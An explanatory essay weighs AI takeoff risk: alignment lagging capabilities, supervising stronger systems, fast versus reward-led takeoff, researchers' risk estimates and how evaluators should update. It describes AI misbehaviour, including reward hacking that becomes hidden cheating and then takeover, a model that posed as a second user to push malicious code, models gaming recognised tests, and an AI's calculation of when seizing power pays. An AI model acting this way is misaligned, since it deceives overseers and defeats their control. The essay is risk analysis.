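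Suppose a capabilities project takes ten weeks, with nine and a half weeks of coding and experiments and half a week of human judgement. An alignment project also takes ten weeks but needs two weeks of judgement. If AI makes the coding and experiments 20 times faster and the judgement takes as long as before, the capabilities project finishes in about one week and the alignment project in 2.4, so alignment falls behind even though both projects are much faster. Even if AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the alignment project would be only five times faster than before, while the capabilities project would be 20 times faster.

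These proportions are invented, and some capabilities research needs a lot of judgement too. But alignment may also lag because some of its experiments could take much longer. The August agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train and was quick to test. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They expect alignment progress to continue but worry that it will be slower than capabilities progress.

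Using more AI systems as researchers won't necessarily help, because good tests are scarce. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas and trying them to designing evaluations that AI can't exploit. METR found that models have so far been poor at designing evaluations. If that doesn't change, AI systems will quickly reduce the faults people can already measure and leave the others to human researchers, who won't work any faster than before.

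Companies also choose how much AI labor to put into alignment. Agents in the August trial cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers, so a company could afford many of them. But Carlsmith worries that companies won't invest enough. He also thinks restraint would be extremely important even if automated alignment research worked. The waiting periods proposed in 2026 would give slower safety work some time to catch up.

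### Supervisors that change and decisions nobody can check

Even with enough time, the plan has to start with an AI that people can trust. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls today's language models "basically fine" but too weak to make a huge difference, and says he doesn't know how to make even a weak AI of the new kind trustworthy.

He adds that a trustworthy supervisor might not stay that way. Suppose a trusted AI supervises a stronger one that keeps discovering new options and ways of thinking, which might change what the stronger AI wants. To follow what it is doing, the supervisor has to learn the same things, and they might change the supervisor's goals too. Soares made a similar argument in 2022 about an AI built to decode another AI's thoughts. The decoder stops being useful if it can't keep up, but if it does, it may go through the same sharp left turn, and people then have to worry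 about whether it is honest.

Current language models mostly avoid this problem because their weights don't change while they work. Developers can use a fresh copy of the same monitor for every job, so it won't drift, but it also won't learn much. If Byrnes is right that a model can't build a deep understanding of a new field from text in its context window alone, a fixed monitor would eventually fail to understand the system it was supervising. Keeping the monitor and the system close in ability, as with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, delays that failure but requires more handovers.

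Byrnes also doubts that a supervisor could oversee an AI by checking only a small sample of its decisions. He imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. Each decision depends on everything the AI has learned about the market, the staff and its own earlier mistakes. A supervisor without that knowledge can't tell whether one decision is sensible. The supervisor would have to repeat most of the project to check even 0.1% of the decisions.

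The August agents' work was much easier to check because each new attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent's knowledge of its earlier work came from a written memory file. A reviewer could read that file, the proposed method and the code. The full records were too long for a monitor to read at once, so it read them in stages. Reviewers can therefore check the knowledge an AI stores as text, even after months of work, provided the text is complete. Its completeness is becoming less certain, since the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Continual learning that changes the weights would make Byrnes's last two objections much stronger.

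Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that many current methods would carry over to the new kind of AI. He named RLHF, interpretability (working out what is happening inside a network) and control (monitoring an AI and limiting what it can do in case it is misaligned). He agreed that one kind of AI could be much harder to align than the other. He still expects a gradual change, because developers would combine the two kinds.

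The three methods probably wouldn't carry over equally well. Control depends least on how an AI learns, because a locked-down computer limits any program running on it, at least until the program is capable enough to break out. Interpretability tools might need rebuilding for a different kind of network, though automated researchers could help. RLHF seems least likely to carry over, since Byrnes's AI would have no human-like behaviour for it to adjust.

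Greenblatt's reply is therefore most convincing if the change is gradual. Language models that people already trust could then study early, weak versions of the new AI and help supervise them. If the change takes a few weeks in one small laboratory, hardly anyone will have time to try this.

Byrnes expects something close to that, so he rejects all three parts of Carlsmith's plan in the form Carlsmith imagines. He sees only two plausible ways for AI to make the world safer. One is a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that greatly reduces the danger from other AI. The other is a very powerful AI that has good motives and does what it thinks best instead of following instructions. People would have to work out beforehand how to give it those motives, with little help from the AI.

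## How do these views change the estimate of takeoff risk?

Readers can combine their answers about speed and training method into a rough estimate of the risk. The table below gives an example with invented figures. Each figure is the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives at that speed and through that training method. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control to misaligned AI.

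| How the superintelligence gets most of its abilities | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5% | 15% |
| Reward | 30% | 70% |

The overall estimate comes from multiplying each figure by the chance of that combination and adding the results. For example, an optimist might give a 70% chance to imitation and a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, while a pessimist might give 10% and 80%. Both treat the two questions as unrelated.

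| Combination | Optimist's chance of it | Adds | Pessimist's chance of it | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, slow | 49% | 2.5 points | 2% | 0.1 points |
| Imitation, fast | 21% | 3.2 points | 8% | 1.2 points |
| Reward, slow | 21% | 6.3 points | 18% | 5.4 points |
| Reward, fast | 9% | 6.3 points | 72% | 50.4 points |
| Total | | about 18% | | about 57% |

The optimist thinks a fast, reward-led takeoff is unlikely, but it still accounts for about a third of the optimist's total risk estimate. With these figures, training method also affects the estimate more than speed does, though other figures could reverse this. The optimist's estimate would rise from 18% to 28% if they adopted only the pessimist's view of speed, and to 39% if they adopted only the pessimist's view of training.

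### What if speed and training method are linked?

Fast takeoff and learning from rewards may well go together. Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes imagines it, would do both. Language models could too, for a different reason. In an August 2026 interview, Ryan Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that AI research is well suited to reinforcement learning. Companies can give a model many small research tasks, such as training a tiny network to a given loss in half the time, and measure the results with software. More of this training would speed up AI research and also make models depend more on rewards.

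Suppose the optimist still gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance overall, but thinks it is 70% likely if rewards lead and 13% likely if imitation leads. The optimist's risk estimate then rises from 18% to 22%. It would rise to 24.5% if takeoff were fast whenever rewards led and never otherwise. The pessimist's estimate could rise only to about 60%, because the pessimist already expects rewards to lead and takeoff to be fast.

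### Where researchers stand

Published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. Inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out.

Byrnes expects a fast, reward-led takeoff. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira gives Byrnes's probability of doom as 90%. That is higher than any figure in the invented table, so Byrnes must think this kind of takeoff is more dangerous than the table's figures imply. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines an empty slot in the AI's code labelled "reward function", and claims nobody knows what to put there to keep the AI from trying to kill everyone.

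Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Evolution could shape what people want only indirectly, by giving them innate drives that shaped their desires over a lifetime. Byrnes expects AI developers to write the drives themselves, which removes one step where things can go wrong. He also thinks a wider range of AI goals might avoid extinction, such as gaining power and then handing it to a human institution.

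Yudkowsky and Soares would probably put figures close to 100% throughout the table. They think that, however long the takeoff lasts, people get only one try and current methods produce the wrong goals, so speed and training method would barely affect the total. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* puts the current chance of survival at about 0% in the most pessimistic researchers' models.

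The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research and expects takeoff to be fast. Its scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which the leading company slows down and people keep control. The group hasn't attached a joint probability to them. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI could also speed up its own adoption by doing the technical work that companies usually hire people to do. He thinks regulation is the main thing that could delay this for more than three years.

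Greenblatt's forecast falls between a fast and a slow takeoff. He expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. He puts the chance that AI will take over by 2040 at around 35% or 40%.

One route he describes starts with reward hacking. Developers train models not to repeat the cheats they catch, but undetected cheats keep earning reward, so models learn to hide their cheating for longer. Eventually these models run the company's research. They might then seize control because that is the most reliable way to get a high score. They might also give the next model bad goals because that helps them finish their current task.

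People's actions could matter as much as takeoff speed or training method. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of takeover at 7% under the plan with the most political support and 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

Paul Christiano long argued that takeoff would be slow. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he writes that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the past nine years or so. He thinks this would make alignment harder, and also worries that developers use RL to train agents "to get as much reward as they can". He estimates the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies nearly 6% in each of the second and third years.

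*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists Christiano's older estimates of a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. His new figures are lower only because they cover the next few years, so they aren't evidence that he has become more optimistic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios. His stated reason, that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, applies at any takeoff speed. Carlsmith also gave a figure of over 10% in an older report, by multiplying the chances of each step towards a catastrophe.

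Matthew Barnett is much more optimistic. He takes GPT-4's grasp of people's intentions as evidence that getting AI to recognise human values is easier than Yudkowsky's colleagues had suggested, though he doesn't think anyone has completely solved the problem. Quintin Pope accepts that takeoff could be fast but expects most alignment methods to keep working, so he would presumably put much lower figures in the fast column.

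| Who | What leads | Speed | Latest stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Near-certain extinction if anyone builds it |
| Byrnes | Reward | Fast | 90% |
| AI Futures Project | Increasingly reward | Fast | No joint figure |
| Greenblatt | Increasingly reward | About a year | 35–40% by 2040 |
| Christiano | Increasingly reward | Possibly fast | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
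| Hubinger | Not part of his stated reason | Not part of his stated reason | Over 10% in ten years |
| Carlsmith | Some of each | Possibly fast | Over 10% (older) |
| Barnett | Imitation | Not part of his argument | No figure attached |

Byrnes once found it baffling that so many researchers put the risk below 50%. He now thinks they are picturing the wrong kind of superintelligence, a version of Claude that gets smarter while its remaining oddities disappear. He says, in what he admits is a caricature, that these researchers worry at least as much about dictatorship or AI-assisted bioterrorism as about ruthless AI.

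### Could a superintelligence keep a human-like base?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that there are only two ways to get to superintelligence, and that both lead to ruthless AI unless someone finds a new alignment method:

- Language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. They stall before superintelligence, and a different kind of AI gets there by pursuing goals.
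- Somebody finds a way for language models to go far beyond human knowledge. To do so, the models have to pursue goals in the same way.

He expects the models to stall. If he is right about the choice, evidence about today's models is less reassuring than it looks, because the table concerns the AI that eventually becomes superintelligent. Someone could be 95% sure that current models are imitators and also 95% sure that a reward-led system will overtake them.

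Both parts of the argument are open to challenge. Byrnes doubts that language models could keep learning just by storing their discoveries as text. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he compares such a model to Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who has to invent a cheaper laser sensor using a database of a thousand textbooks' worth of knowledge. But language models have already been trained on modern science, so the comparison fits developing an entirely new science better than taking the next step in an existing one.

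The second possibility is the weaker part, because an AI that started by imitating people could keep human-like goals even if it pursued them very effectively. Byrnes expects the human influence to fade, as it does in his sealed-box example. But nobody in that example corrects the models, which real developers could do by repeating the AI's character training.

Suppose each round of learning removes 10% of the human-like influence that remains. After 24 rounds, only 8% is left. If developers restore half of whatever is missing after every round, the influence levels off at about 91%. But if the AI learns so fast that they can do this only after every tenth round, the influence eventually falls to about 21% before each repair. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether character training would work this well on a superintelligence, but the example illustrates how a fast takeoff could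 turn an AI with a human-like base into a reward-led one.

Greenblatt gave Dwarkesh an example that suggests models can inherit traits their latest rewards don't encourage. Google DeepMind noticed that its models kept lamenting that they were failures. RL alone didn't produce this behaviour in a base model. It came from a set of training examples, and it persisted even after researchers removed every example that looked depressed. Greenblatt attributes this to companies training new models on data from earlier ones. Kindness or a tendency to deceive might persist in the same way.

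Byrnes also objects in *Foom & Doom 2* that even if human-like AI systems became able to do all the work people do, they would probably invent the more dangerous kind, just as people might. He sees no particular reason to think they would be wiser or better at cooperating than people. A human-like superintelligence could therefore be a temporary stage, though it might also be much better than people at making its successor safe.

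Byrnes hasn't ruled out this third case, but achieving it would probably take continuing effort. The reader who raised it thought developers would probably make such an AI ruthless by accident, unless they really knew what they were doing or were extremely lucky. If the pessimist moved 30 percentage points from "reward" to "human-like base" and gave that case a 10% risk in a slow takeoff and 30% in a fast one, the pessimist's total would fall from 57% to about 46%.

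### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a more general argument, which doesn't depend on Byrnes's two possibilities:

1. Anything like current training methods will give AI a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn reward during training.
2. The future such an AI would most want is one that people would consider worthless.
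3. A superintelligence could take over the world and create that future.

Carlsmith replied to this argument shortly before he joined Anthropic. He thinks the claim about strange motives is plausible but not certain. Models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, and when they have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued recognisable aims, such as finishing a task. He hasn't yet seen especially worrying cases of AI going rogue for an alien long-term goal, though he warns that this could change fast.

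His main objection is that strange motives needn't be dangerous. An AI that would run the universe forever might need exactly the right values, because it would push them to extremes. He thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. For comparison, image-recognition software doesn't see as people do, since it can mistake a doctored picture for something no person would see in it, but it still recognises most ordinary cats. Recognising a cat takes a less exact idea of cats than designing the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an AI may need only a rough idea of honesty to reject a dishonest plan.

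Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. This AI is unsafe only if the two differ in a situation where it could do serious harm, and the difference leads it to do that harm. People disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre hypothetical cases, and we still trust many of them.

Carlsmith also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as if it would cost the AI nothing. An AI might want power but also dislike the methods it would have to use, or fear the consequences of failure. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 points to it, the necessary deception costs 6, and failure costs another 20. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth:

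10p − 6 − 20(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 87%. Good security could therefore keep this AI safe without changing its preferences. But it would become dangerous once it was capable enough to be confident of success. If it found a method that didn't count as deception by its own standards, the 6 points would disappear and the threshold would fall to about 67%.

Carlsmith still worries about this kind of workaround, among other problems. Developers could strengthen the AI's dislike of deception, but overdoing it might make the AI too cautious to be useful. A concept such as lying might also stop applying properly once the AI began to understand the world in a new way. An AI with strange motives might behave well only until it had a real chance to take over.

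Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely heavily on the idea that slightly wrong values would be disastrous, because he doesn't expect current methods to get even that close. The book's online material adds that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could make an AI more intelligent while it has no chance to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before trusting it with more. This plan is reasonable if there is time for the tests, so it is much more convincing for a slow takeoff.

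On balance, Carlsmith's reply weakens the claim that doom is nearly certain, especially for AI that isn't yet powerful enough to take over easily. It doesn't show that the risk is small. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AI that is smarter than people, and hopes that earlier systems will help find a better way to build superintelligence.

### What should change an evaluator's estimate?

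Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often treat Bing's threats as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the lack of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Good results should also count as evidence, though each one may be weaker evidence than a bad result.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that RL has given a model a general drive to cheat. A model with that drive would pass a certain test 80% of the time, and one without it would pass 90%. A failure should raise the evaluator's estimate to 67%, while a pass should lower it only to 47%. Ten independent passes would lower it to about 24%. But if the model recognises the test and would pass with or without the drive, the passes shouldn't change the estimate.

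Evaluators also need to know which part of the risk table an observation affects.

| Observation | What it should change |
|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research, and progress speeds up | The chance of a fast takeoff |
| RL gives a model abilities that its base model almost never showed | The chance that rewards lead |
| A model invents ways to cheat that are unlike those in its training | The risk if rewards lead |
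| A model behaves well on very hard tasks that it doesn't recognise as tests | The risk from language models, including those with a human-like base |

Novel cheating matters because RL can reinforce either one trick or a general tendency to seek high scores. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a narrow habit of often writing the expected test answers into its code. He contrasted this with a 2026 UK AI Security Institute exercise in which a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created a second account and posed as another user who needed the change. Greenblatt thinks evaluators would still find something fairly similar in the training of most such models, but that models now generalise further from it.

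Evaluators should look at the worst behaviour as well as the average. Since early 2025, Greenblatt has expected misbehaviour to become rarer while the worst cases become more severe. He says events have roughly matched this, apart from a recent rise in frequency that surprised him. Patel asked how anyone could disprove a theory that predicts doom even as test results improve. Greenblatt replied that better results are still good news, and that he would be more worried if they were getting worse. But evaluators have to consider whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat only where nobody will notice.

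Evaluators learn little about this from easy tasks because the simplest way to score well is usually to do the work. In Greenblatt's experience, models behave worst when a task is at the limit of their abilities and they keep trying for a long time. A fixed test becomes easier with each new model, so evaluators have to keep replacing it with harder ones. Companies that automate their research will use models at that limit most of the time.

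These observations shouldn't change Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AGI much, because it wouldn't inherit anything from language models. An evaluator who shares his view would be more interested in a small program that had learned a language, or another complex skill, without human examples to copy.
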